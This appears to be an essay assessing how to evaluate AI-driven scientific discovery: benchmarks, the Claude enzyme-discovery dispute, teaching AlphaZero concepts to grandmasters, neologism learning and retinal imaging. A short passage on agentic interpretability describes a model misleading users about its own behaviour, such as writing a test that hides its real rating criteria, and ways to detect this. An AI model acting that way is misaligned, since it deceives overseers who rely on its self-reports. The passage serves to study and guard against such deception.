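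The agents earned almost none of these points, partly because of the benchmark's design. Some tasks supply only one block of data, with no natural second source, and an agent working in one continuous session cannot prove that it fixed its criteria before looking at the data. Still, agents rarely held data back even when they could have. Planned tasks would release the validation data only after an agent has recorded its claim.

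### Withholding a known result

Researchers can also hide a known result and see whether a system finds it. *TruthInsightBench* gives up to 10 of the 100 points on each task for matching two hidden findings from the original study. Other benchmarks rely on this method much more. FIRE-Bench, for example, scores a system by the precision and recall of its claims against those of the original study.

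Grading is fairly easy because the answer is known. A failure is also informative, because a system that misses a strong effect in data that contains it will probably miss weaker ones, but a pass is much harder to interpret.

A model that seems to discover a pattern may be repeating one from its training data. Suppose that, to prevent this, researchers train a model only on texts from before 1900, give it the British navy's records of scurvy, and ask what prevents the disease. If it proposes a missing nutrient, the answer can't have come from texts about vitamin C. But the researchers chose scurvy because they know it has a dietary cause, and they chose records that include what the sailors ate. Someone in 1900 would have had to decide that diet was worth examining, among many other possible causes.

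Benchmarks deliberately build in this kind of hindsight. *TruthInsightBench* includes a study only if at least two of its main results could first be re-derived from the data. This is fair to the agents, but a scientist with a new dataset has no assurance that it contains a finding, and part of the skill is recognising when it doesn't. *Discovery Foundation Models* (Yang, Yin and Wu, 2026) similarly argues that most current systems start with a question, variables and a standard of success that people have already chosen, and are much weaker when progress requires changing these.

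People have already found every withheld result, so a system could be excellent at recovering human discoveries and still miss everything in M minus H. If the system reports something true that the original study missed, its precision falls. Rationale overlap has the same flaw, except that it compares the system with an expert instead of a published paper.

AlphaZero learned human chess concepts without training on human games, so it can't have memorized them. This makes it stronger evidence than most cases, but still weak evidence that the program can discover chess concepts people haven't.

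### Who found the enzyme system?

A dispute that began in September 2026 shows that novelty is hard to establish outside a benchmark. On 23 September, *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced that Anthropic's model Claude had made a discovery in biology "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists first noticed as an odd pattern of repeated DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

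Anthropic's scientists asked Claude to search a huge database for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. About 950 agents worked for about 21 hours. According to Business Today's *Claude finds novel enzyme in DNA* (2026), they identified more than 200,000 of these enzymes, selected about 3,500 candidate systems, and narrowed those to the 20 most compelling. One agent noticed a long row of repeated DNA beside the gene for such an enzyme in viruses that infect bacteria. It counted the repeats, measured their spacing, and searched the literature for earlier descriptions before the candidate went to the scientists. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

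A 2021 paper in the *Journal of Virology* had already described the enzyme in a virus called MarsHill, along with a neighbouring stretch of non-coding DNA, as Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* points out. Anthropic didn't claim that the enzyme was new. Its narrower claim, according to the Reuters report that NDTV published as *Anthropic Says Claude AI Helped Discover Novel Enzyme System*, was that Claude appeared to be the first to recognise the repeats and an additional protein of unknown function.

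Days later the New York Times reported an objection, in an article the Irish Times reprinted as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that the finding matched his team's work and that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. According to The Insider's summary of the New York Times article, *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, Mestre says he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year ago. He had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and of a manuscript about the enzymes, and worried that Anthropic had used them in training.

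Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude had not learned from users' conversations, and that its molecular biology team had no access to those conversations. The first point doesn't really answer Mestre, whose work was unpublished. The agent's literature search could not have found that work either.

Mestre has since been more cautious about how it happened. In an October CNN report, carried by Scripps News as *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, he said he could not demonstrate that Anthropic had deliberately taken his work, but he still called the two findings essentially the same. He thinks either information about his work reached the model through training or, more plausibly, the search involved much more existing knowledge and human direction than "autonomous discovery" suggests. Anthropic did not respond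 to CNN's request for comment.

If Mestre's account is right, the repeats had not been published, but experts in the field already knew about them. It is still unclear whether Claude's training data included them, because outsiders can't check his uploads or Anthropic's denial.

Some evidence suggests that Claude didn't need to remember anything about the repeats to find them. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave the same DNA to seven of its models. With the sequences pasted into the prompt, the four most capable models noticed the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When the sequences were in files and the models had analysis tools, detection fell to 32% for one model, and in 39% of those attempts it never read a long enough stretch to see more than one repeat. The models' success therefore depended heavily on reading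 the DNA. Anthropic's technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* (Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues), also attributes the finding to internal signals in the model Mythos 5 that respond to repeated DNA.

This means memory isn't needed to explain how agents noticed the repeats. But agents also had to decide which of thousands of candidates deserved a report, and something Claude had read might have influenced that decision. Planting artificial repeats beside other enzymes would help test this, by showing whether agents singled those out as often.

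A second discovery in the same week gives Anthropic some support. According to Infobae, a team that included Stanford researchers reported finding similar arrays beside a different family of enzymes, using a model trained only on DNA. Because its training data included no dissertations or other text, the model must have found the pattern from sequences alone.

Mestre's suggestion about human direction is also reasonable. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, notes that four of the technical report's six authors are senior molecular biologists and domain experts. They chose to search for reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes that often work with a partner protein and RNA that doesn't code for protein in bacteria. That choice already drew on much expert knowledge about where to look.

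### Errors are unfamiliar too

Mistakes can be as surprising as real discoveries, so a pattern isn't more likely to be real just because nobody has seen it before. Suppose a system reports 200 patterns, of which 100 are real and 100 are errors. Experts recognise 80 of the real patterns, and also 10 of the errors, because these match mistaken beliefs they already hold. That leaves 20 real patterns and 90 errors unrecognised. An unfamiliar pattern therefore has about an 18% chance of being real, down from 50% before experts reviewed the list.

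The general rule is

odds that an unfamiliar pattern is real = original odds × (share of real patterns that are unfamiliar ÷ share of errors that are unfamiliar).

In a field where people know very little, nearly all real patterns and nearly all errors are unfamiliar. The ratio of these two proportions is then close to 1, so unfamiliarity is almost no evidence of whether a pattern is real. It is evidence that a pattern is real only when errors are more likely to be familiar than real patterns are, which could happen with a language model that mostly repeats popular misconceptions. Anyone looking for machine-unique knowledge still has to search among the unfamiliar patterns, but should expect many errors there.

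Searching for oddities makes this worse, because faulty measurements and bad analyses also look odd. In one *TruthInsightBench* task, the data contain extreme spikes that resemble a new physical resonance but might come from the method used to draw a curve between the measured points. Researchers can check by trying other methods and moving the points slightly to see whether the spikes remain. In *Discovery Foundation Models*, Yang, Yin and Wu similarly warn that an apparent unknown can disappear after better calibration, a literature search or a comparison with a stronger baseline.

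The agents tested on the benchmark earned over 80% of the points for novelty and at most 16% of the points for controls. They produced new claims easily but rarely ran the checks that would have shown which claims were wrong.

In experiments, the repeats gave rise to distinct short RNAs, which is evidence that ART is more than a curious stretch of DNA. The system's function is still unknown, and replication on new data would help. Mestre's work might already provide some replication. If his group found the same repeats independently, the finding is more likely to be right, though less new than Anthropic announced.

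## Teaching a machine's concepts to people

A pattern can be real and new but still useless to people who can't learn it. Once someone had noticed the repeats beside the ART enzymes, any biologist could see them in the DNA. A chess program's reason for moving its queen is harder to share. Researchers can record the program's activations and the move it chooses, but a player can't use either in the next game.

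Schut and colleagues tried to extract concepts from AlphaZero and teach them to four chess grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Like many chess coaches, they taught each concept through a set of puzzles that share it, without putting it into words. They then tested the grandmasters on new puzzles.

### Finding a vector behind a plan

Before choosing a move, AlphaZero searches many lines of play, each a sequence of moves and replies, and ends up favouring one. Schut and colleagues assumed that a plan lasting several moves reflects one or more concepts, and that these leave a trace in the network's activations. They looked for a concept vector v that satisfies

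v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t,

where z⁺ₜ is the list of activations at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ is the same for a rejected line. This covers plans that bring something about, such as more active pieces. Other plans avoid something, such as losing a piece, and for these the researchers reverse the inequality. When the search rates two lines almost equally, the choice between them may be arbitrary, so the researchers leave that pair out.

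Suppose a layer had only three activations, with values (4, 2, 7) in the chosen line and (1, 2, 9) in the rejected one. The vector (1, 0, 0) satisfies the inequality, since 4 is more than 1, but so does (0, 0, −1), since −7 is more than −9. To narrow the options, the researchers add comparisons with rejected lines that branch off later in the plan. Among the vectors that satisfy every comparison, they take the one with the smallest total

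|v₁| + |v₂| + … + |v_d|,

which tends to set most entries to zero. This is how they leave out whatever is irrelevant to the concept. (A vector of zeros would satisfy the inequalities as written, so the search also has to require some minimum difference.)

The two layers that Schut and colleagues searched have 16,384 activations each, but a ten-step line with rejected lines branching off at five points gives only about 50 inequalities for a vector to satisfy. Some vector will almost always satisfy so few, whether or not AlphaZero uses a concept there, so finding one is weak evidence on its own.

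An earlier version of the study, Schut's *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), includes a test called amplification. The researchers add some of the vector to the activations partway through the network and let the rest of the computation run. In simplified form,

new z = z + αv,

where α sets the strength. If v stands for a particular kind of plan, and adding it makes the network more likely to choose moves that fit the plan, then v influences the choice of move.

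The researchers ran this test on the Strategic Test Suite, a collection of chess positions that people have sorted by strategic theme, and not on the newly discovered concepts. The test therefore supports the general method for finding vectors, but there is no direct evidence that AlphaZero's moves in the grandmasters' puzzles depend on the new concepts.

### Teaching another network first

Schut and colleagues used two filters to decide which vectors were worth teaching to grandmasters. The first was teachability, which they measured by testing whether a second network could learn them.

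The researchers began with positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, disagree about the best move. By the Elo formula, the stronger version would score about 0.61 points a game against the weaker one. The disagreement probably comes from something AlphaZero learned late in its training, which is less likely to be basic.

For each vector, the researchers collected prototypes, which are positions whose chosen and rejected lines satisfy the same inequalities. They divided these at random into a training set and a test set. As the student, they used a copy of AlphaZero saved earlier in its training, which could play chess but chose the same move as the finished program (the teacher) in fewer than 20% of test positions. In symbols,

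overlap = (1/N) Σ 1[student's top move = teacher's top move],

where N is the number of test positions and the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 otherwise.

They then trained the student to match the teacher's move probabilities on the training set, by minimising

loss = Σ KL(π_teacher, π_student),

where π is the list of probabilities that a network gives to the legal moves and KL is a standard measure of how far apart two such lists are. Afterwards they measured the overlap on the test set again. The student had never seen these positions, so it couldn't have memorised the answers.

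Almost any lesson from a stronger player might help a weaker one, so the researchers trained other students on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a comparison. If the overlap rose from 15% to 45% after concept puzzles but only to 25% after random positions, 20 of the 30 percentage points would come from using the concept puzzles.

In the experiments, students that trained on concept puzzles improved much more than students that trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of puzzles, the puzzle-trained students reached a level that took AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of self-play training. They also did better on random positions, which slightly weakens the claim that they had learned one specific concept. Some of the benefit may have come from the puzzles being good teaching material in general.

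This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues link the figure to the requirement that the student start with less than 20% overlap, so it is unclear how many concepts they dropped because a student failed to learn them.

### Comparing AlphaZero's games with human games

The remaining vectors could still represent human concepts that AlphaZero had arrived at by itself, so the second filter scored each one for novelty.

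The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through AlphaZero's network and recorded the activations. From each collection they computed a set of basis vectors, which are building blocks that can reproduce the activations when combined in different amounts. They then tried to rebuild the concept vector from each set:

novelty = min ‖v − Σ βᵢuᵢ(human)‖² − min ‖v − Σ γᵢuᵢ(AlphaZero)‖².

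The u's are the basis vectors, and β and γ are the coefficients that give the closest fit. If the human basis vectors leave an error of 0.30 and AlphaZero's leave 0.22, the novelty score is 0.08. Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if AlphaZero's basis vectors fitted it better for every number of basis vectors they tried. This removed 27.1% of the concepts that had passed the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidate concepts, about 24 would survive the first filter and 17 or 18 would survive both.

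Some independent evidence suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games don't. In one layer of its network, 17,184 positions from its games span 8,269 independent directions, about 5% more than the 7,857 spanned by the same number of positions from human games. Greater variety in the positions themselves doesn't seem to explain the difference, because the unprocessed board positions span almost the same number of directions in both cases.

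But grandmasters' games don't show everything they know. A player may understand an idea well but rarely use it because strong opponents prevent it. The score also probably favours AlphaZero's basis vectors a little, since the concept vectors come from AlphaZero's games too. One way to check would be to compute the score for vectors that represent well-known human concepts. If most of those also passed, passing would be poor evidence of novelty.

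### Four world champions

Schut and colleagues gave each grandmaster three or four concepts, with different concepts for each player. In the first phase, the grandmaster solved four puzzles per concept without help. In the second, they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines. In the third, they solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

In one first-phase puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square, e3. AlphaZero moves the bishop further along the same diagonal, to g5, where Black can attack it by pushing a pawn to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3. The pawn move has weakened the protection around Black's king, which justifies the apparently wasted bishop move. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which are normally worth much less, and still have the better position. If Black's pawn were still on its original square,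 the same sacrifice would lose.

The researchers describe this puzzle's concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve longer-term goals, often by improving the placement of pieces. This description fits a lot of good chess, and the researchers call their descriptions a best effort, acknowledging that it may not be clear what the examples have in common. They also fitted a graph connecting the new concept to known ones, which linked it to gaining space and recapturing pieces. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of the four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

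The full results were:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

The published paper gives the last result as 7 of 15, but the 6-percentage-point gain it prints would fit 7 of 16. The final score of 44% in Schut's earlier version also fits 7 of 16. Either way, this grandmaster solved one more puzzle than before.

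Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51 or 52. If every puzzle were equally hard and every answer independent, a difference this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. All four grandmasters improved, but that would happen one time in 16 if each were equally likely to get better or worse.

Schut and colleagues also analysed the results by concept. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The reported average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because if every change is a whole number of puzzles, the smallest value consistent with these results is about 0.3. The average gain is still more than twice that, so the improvement may well be real, but the evidence is much weaker than the reported standard error implies.

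### What else could explain the improvement

Unlike the student networks, the grandmasters had no control group, so nobody knows how much four similar players would have improved after studying random positions from AlphaZero's games, or after doing only the first set of puzzles.

Schut and colleagues concede that the lesson may have primed the grandmasters to look for more complex and counterintuitive moves in general. They argue that top players are probably less susceptible to this because they routinely look for such moves. The argument is reasonable, but the design of the lesson counts against it. The grandmasters saw 12 or 16 puzzles and would have had to work out for themselves which four belonged to each concept. A general lesson, such as to distrust the obvious attacking move, would have been much easier to pick up than three or four unlabelled concepts.

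The researchers could distinguish priming from learning specific concepts by teaching each grandmaster only half of the concepts and testing them on every concept. Priming should raise scores on both halves, whereas learning specific concepts should mainly raise scores on the half that was taught.

The grandmasters were also given different puzzles before and after the lesson, so that they couldn't rely on remembering the answers. The researchers allocated the puzzles at random, so there is no reason to expect the later ones to be easier. But with so few puzzles, a player who solves 40% of them on average could easily get two or three more right in one set of 16 than in another by luck alone. The fourth grandmaster's gain of one puzzle is therefore not evidence of learning by itself.

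An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. This measures how well the grandmasters predict AlphaZero (simulatability), and only indirectly how well they play. In Schut's earlier version, one grandmaster dismissed one of AlphaZero's moves as almost certainly wrong. AlphaZero is the stronger player and was probably right, but some positions have two good moves, and grandmasters got no credit for finding the other one. As in the study of professional Go players, a separate program could score the moves that didn't match, to check whether the grandmasters had learned more than how to imitate AlphaZero.

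Schut and colleagues also do not report whether the grandmasters still recognised the ideas a month later or used them in a game. They published all the puzzles, so outsiders can check AlphaZero's moves, but nobody else can rescore the grandmasters' individual answers, which were withheld for privacy.

Schut and colleagues call this a preliminary study and a proof of concept, which seems right. The study shows that their method finds positions where world champions usually don't choose AlphaZero's move, and that another network can learn to choose AlphaZero's move in similar positions. It also shows that four champions matched AlphaZero more often after studying its solutions, but not that they learned the particular concepts behind the vectors.

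### Passing a discovery on

For a concept to become a lasting part of H, people who learned it from a machine must be able to teach it to others. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether this happens in *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*. They used a much simpler task than chess, but had 1,155 participants and a proper control condition.

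Participants made ten moves through a network of 12 points joined by links. Each link gave or cost a fixed number of points, from −50 to +400, and players could see only the links leading out of their current position. Someone who always took the largest immediate reward could earn at most 10 × 200 = 2,000 points. The best strategy was to accept three early losses, which opened up the links worth 400:

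3 × (−50) + 7 × 400 = 2,650.

A small neural network learned this by trial and error in about five minutes of training. It saw no further ahead than the participants did, but it trained on 1,000 different networks, while the first participants had time for six.

Brinkmann and colleagues set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. Half of the populations had only human players. In the other half, three of the eight first-generation players were machines, and all later generations were entirely human. From the second generation on, each participant saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from. Participants knew that some players might be machines, but not which ones. They watched and copied the chosen player's solutions to four networks, tried each network themselves, and then solved four new ones for the next generation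 to watch.

In the populations without machines, one person out of 600 discovered the best strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People picked up the strategy in all 15 populations with machines. In nine of these, at least some people used it in every later generation, and in the other six it died out.

The advantage shrank over time. In the first generation that learned from others, participants in the populations with machines scored about 405 points more per network than those in the human-only populations. By the last generation, three steps of human teaching later, the difference was about 229 points (95% confidence interval: 72 to 407).

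No one played the same network twice outside the lessons, so participants were not just copying moves. In the populations with machines, between 30% and 50% of people in each later generation also wrote that they were deliberately accepting losses, although nobody passed these notes on. Almost no one in the human-only populations wrote this. People could state this strategy in a sentence, which was not true of the grandmasters' concepts.

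These results call for caution mainly because accepting a small loss for a larger gain is already a familiar idea. Participants only lacked the knowledge that it worked in this game. The scores also made it obvious whom to copy, whereas a chess player who watches one strange move has no such score to judge it by. In the populations with machines, 90% of the first learners chose to copy a machine.

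Brinkmann and colleagues report that they tuned the task's difficulty. In pilot experiments, people found simple strategies without help from machines, and couldn't learn strategies that needed long, exact sequences of moves. The final task lies between these extremes. The experiment therefore shows that people can preserve a machine's discovery if it is hard to find and easy to learn, but not how many of the discoveries in M minus H meet both conditions.

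A simulation varied how hard a strategy was to discover and how hard it was to pass on. Machines gave a lasting benefit only when people were unlikely to find the strategy themselves but could pass it on fairly reliably. The benefit disappeared when learners copied someone at random instead of the highest scorer. This is a problem for fields like medicine, where it can take years to find out who has the better method.

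### A model as the teacher

Both experiments taught by demonstration, and neither AlphaZero nor the game-playing network could answer questions. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes using large language models (LLMs) as teachers. In agentic interpretability, a model takes the initiative in helping someone understand it over several turns of conversation. It keeps track of what the person knows and finds confusing, and the person gradually comes to understand the model's behavior better. The paper contrasts this with inspective interpretability, which examines a model's internal parts.

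In their hypothetical chess example, a version of AlphaZero that can converse finds that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional play. It then introduces a new concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles just beyond the player's current ability, and answers questions about why another move fails. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar, since the grandmasters in their study saw AlphaZero's preferred lines but couldn't try a different move and see its reply.

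A pleasant conversation is no evidence that anyone has learned anything, so Kim and colleagues propose testing the learner on new examples. Let f be a function that gives the correct label for a concept, such as whether super_chess_37 is present in a position. The learner sees a new case x and gives a label ĉ, and the score is

accuracy = share of new cases where ĉ = f(x).

Kim and colleagues compare this to simulatability. It also resembles the test that Schut and colleagues used on their student networks. If nobody can compute f, Kim and colleagues would measure a later effect, such as whether the player's Elo rating rises.

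Kim and colleagues concede that teaching through conversation with a model will be hard to evaluate. In most experiments, the researcher can give everyone the same explanation. Here the learner's questions and mistakes shape the explanation, so the person is part of the method being tested, which they call "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two learners may have very different conversations, and a small change in wording can change the model's replies. If one learner does better, it is difficult to know whether the concept was easier, the learner was quicker, or the conversation happened to go well.

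A randomised trial could help show whether conversations about a machine's concept teach it to people. Researchers could randomly assign participants to a conversation about the concept or an equally long one about something else, then compare the groups' average accuracy. The conversations wouldn't need to be identical, just as lessons don't need to be identical in trials of human tutoring. But the trial would need many participants, and very few people are qualified to learn a concept at the limits of world-championship chess.

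Kim and colleagues suggest reducing the cost by using language models in place of human learners during development. Poché and colleagues' results give reason for caution, because a simulated learner might score well without using the explanations, particularly if the learner and the teacher come from the same developer.

### When the teacher is mistaken or uncooperative

Kim and colleagues point out that models, like people, often can't accurately explain their own behavior. Most native speakers, for example, can produce a grammatical sentence but would struggle to state the rules it follows. A model could therefore teach people a false account of itself even if it explains well and isn't trying to deceive them.

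Agentic interpretability depends on the model cooperating, so Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it may be the wrong tool when a model is trying to mislead its user. They recommend inspective methods for high-stakes safety work such as looking for hidden goals. In 2025 they wrote that most advanced language models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and they called this a window of opportunity for developing agentic interpretability. That judgment applied to the models of the time and has to be made again for each new one.

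The test on new examples partly protects against false teaching if the model doesn't control the test. Suppose a model teaches someone that it rates polite answers highly, when it actually gives high ratings to answers that agree with the user. If the model also writes the test, it can choose only examples where polite answers agree and rude ones disagree, and the learner will get full marks. Researchers should choose the examples themselves, include polite answers that disagree, and record the model's actual ratings as the correct labels rather than asking the model what its ratings would be.

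Kim and colleagues also suggest "open-model surgery", in which researchers would change something inside the model during the conversation, for instance by amplifying some activations, and ask it to explain the effect. A deceptive model would have to keep its false explanation consistent with changes it might not anticipate. The method is still a proposal. An inconsistent answer could also come from poor self-knowledge as easily as from deception.

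### Making a new word

To discuss a machine concept such as super_chess_37, people need a word that refers to the right thing. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that some machine concepts need new words and describes a way to make them. Researchers add a new word to a language model's vocabulary, use it in ordinary sentences, and train only the list of numbers that represents it. The rest of the model isn't changed, so it behaves as before when nobody uses the word.

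Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested this method, called neologism learning, on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small Google model. A typical training example asks how to get promoted and adds a request for a certain kind of answer, with the new word naming the kind. Next to it are an answer that shows the concept and an ordinary answer that does not. Training adjusts the word's numbers e to solve

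minimise over e: average loss(prompt, answer with the concept, ordinary answer),

where the loss falls as the first answer becomes more probable, both in itself and relative to the second. The meaning of the word comes entirely from the answers that follow it.

The researchers measured success as

gap closed = (score with the word − ordinary score) / (score of training answers − ordinary score).

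Across seven simple concepts, such as flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, the new words closed 92% of the gap on average, so the model had learned to use them. To test whether it could also explain them, the researchers asked it questions about each word, and a stronger model summarised its replies as an instruction. They then replaced the new word with that instruction and measured the effect, a method they call plug-in evaluation. The instructions closed 83% of the gap on average.

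This is a useful test of faithfulness, because a description that doesn't affect the model's behaviour is probably not a good account of what the word means to the model. But a high score doesn't guarantee an accurate description. The instruction for "wrong answers" was to be overtly enthusiastic and confused, or else unhelpful and brief, perhaps replying with a random string of characters. It closed 127% of the gap because it described something more extreme than the concept and produced worse answers than the training examples had.

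The model also described one learned habit poorly. A new word that made it overuse "like" closed 103% of the gap, but an instruction based on the model's own description of the word closed only 32%. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that even the 32% came partly from the stronger model detecting the repeated "likes" in the replies. This is a small example of Kim and colleagues' point that models lack insight into their own behaviour.

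Some descriptions worked on machines but would mean little to a person. When the researchers asked for synonyms of the word that produced single-sentence answers, one suggestion was "lack". Asking for "a lack answer" cut the average length from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. On a different model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, it cut the median from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) similarly describes them as consistent for the model but making little sense to us. "Lack" is a fairly good explanation by plug-in evaluation, but a person who read it would probably have no idea what to expect.

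All the learners in these experiments were models, and people had chosen most of the concepts. The concept closest to a machine's own was "likely", meaning an answer that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable than a reference answer. Few people could say what such answers have in common. With a new word for the concept, 67% of Gemma's answers were "likely" in this sense, compared with 28% when the researchers put five examples in the prompt instead.

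This concept would suit a test of human learners. Researchers could show people pairs of answers and ask which one Gemini assigns a higher probability. They would run the test before and after each person talks with a model that has learned the word. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and the correct answers would come from Gemini's computed probabilities, so the teacher couldn't influence them. The two answers in each pair would need to be about the same length. 63% of Gemma's replies were also short when it was asked for a "likely" answer, so people could otherwise improve just by learning to pick the shorter one.

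## Medical images: from an explanation to a tested hypothesis

The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles never received a description of what they were supposed to learn. Doctors usually need one, because if someone can name and measure a feature, others can check it on new patients. The most complete attempt to identify such a feature from a network concerns the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which ophthalmologists could not do.

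The task has no clinical use, since a patient's sex is normally in the records. But it suits research, because most collections of medical images include the patient's sex, and that label doesn't depend on a doctor's reading of the image.

### How well the networks perform

Poplin and colleagues reported the ability in 2018, in research on predicting cardiovascular risk from the retina. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, give the earlier network's AUC as 0.97. AUC stands for "area under the curve", and has a simple meaning here:

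AUC = probability that a random man's photograph scores higher for "male" than a random woman's.

Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

Korot and colleagues used an automated Google service to train their own network, without writing code, on 173,819 photographs from UK Biobank, a large British health study. On other photographs from the same study, its AUC was 0.93 and its accuracy 86.5%. Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital, where many patients had eye disease. Among the Moorfields photographs, accuracy was 85.4% for those without damage near the fovea (the spot that gives the sharpest vision) and 69.4% for those with it.

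The network also correctly classified 77.0% of the photographs that specialists had rejected because the main structures weren't clear enough. Korot and colleagues suspect that it detects slight variations in brightness that people can't see. If so, a list of visible anatomical differences can't fully explain its performance.

Other teams have found the same ability. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) reached 82.9% accuracy in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*. According to a review, *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology*, a network by Munk and colleagues had an AUC of 0.80 with photographs and 0.90 with three-dimensional scans. Several of these projects used UK Biobank, so they are not fully independent, but the Moorfields result makes it unlikely that the whole effect is an artifact of one dataset.

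Before looking for visible features, Dieck and colleagues tested a genetic idea. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one of them off at random, which might leave a patchwork in the retina that a network could detect. Women with Turner syndrome have only one X chromosome, so they have no patchwork. If the network relied on the patchwork, it should have classified many of these women as male. It classified 33 of 36 as female, so the researchers dropped the idea. They could test it without a heat map because they had images from people who lacked the proposed cause.

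### Fourteen hypotheses from two kinds of picture

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), treated explanations as a source of guesses. Their method has four phases:

1. Train a network and check that it can do the task.
2. Look at visualisations of the network and write down possible differences between men's and women's eyes.
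3. Measure those differences in photographs that played no part in training.
4. Measure the ones that pass again, in a larger set of new photographs.

They trained their network on 3,306 photographs, far fewer than the 1.8 million used to train Poplin's, and got a weaker result. The AUC was 0.66 on a public collection and 0.73 on photographs from a hospital in Vancouver. An identical network trained on shuffled labels did no better than chance.

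For phase 2 they used heat maps and feature visualisation. The heat maps, made with Guided Grad-CAM, one of the methods that failed the original randomisation checks, highlighted the blood vessels and the optic disc, the pale circle where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In feature visualisation, a program repeatedly adjusts a photograph to raise the network's output for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more prominent, sharper-edged disc, while the disc faded in the "female" versions.

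As in the research on knots, a misleading heat map does limited harm here, because a bad guess should fail in phase 3 or 4. The main problem is what the heat map leaves out. Other researchers' heat maps had highlighted the macula, the central area around the fovea, but Delavari and colleagues didn't notice it as a theme, and say they therefore didn't explore it as a source of differences.

An earlier version of the study, *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (2023), describes a better network, with an AUC of 0.79 on the Vancouver photographs. The researchers visualised the simpler one because its pictures were easier to understand. This is a sensible way to get ideas, but it could not have led to hypotheses about anything that only the better network had learned.

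### What survived on new eyes

The researchers turned their impressions into 14 measurable claims. A program traced the vessels as a graph, in which nodes are the points where vessels meet or end and branches are the stretches between them. Effect size here is Cohen's d:

d = (difference between the two averages) / (standard deviation).

| Claim about men's eyes | d in 100 photographs | d in 400 new photographs | Result |
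|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | Held |
| More vessel nodes | 0.98 | 0.30 | Held |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | Held |
| More vessel coverage, upper quadrant on the temple side | 0.61 | 0.19 | Held |
| Darker ring around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | Held |
| Larger optic disc | 0.71 | 0.12 | Failed second test |
| More vessel coverage, whole retina | 0.59 | 0.01 | Failed second test |
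| Smaller vessel-free zone at the fovea | 0.55 | 0.02 | Failed second test |
| More vessel coverage, lower quadrant on the temple side | 0.51 | 0.05 | Failed second test |
| More vessel coverage, macula | 0.39 | – | Not retested |
| More vessel coverage, upper quadrant on the nose side | 0.28 | – | Failed first test |
| More vessel coverage, lower quadrant on the nose side | 0.23 | – | Failed first test |
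| Sharper edge of the optic disc | 0.22 | – | Failed first test |
| Brighter optic disc | 0.07 | – | Failed first test |

Delavari and colleagues report that nine claims passed the first test, but ten have p-values below 0.05. Their text lists macular coverage among the nine and omits whole-retina coverage, while their second test includes whole-retina coverage and omits macular coverage. This is probably a clerical error, but nobody retested the macular claim as a result.

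Every effect shrank in the second test. This is normal, because selecting the claims that look strongest in a small sample also selects those exaggerated by chance. Without the 400 new photographs, the study would have reported a difference in optic disc size with a p-value below 0.0001.

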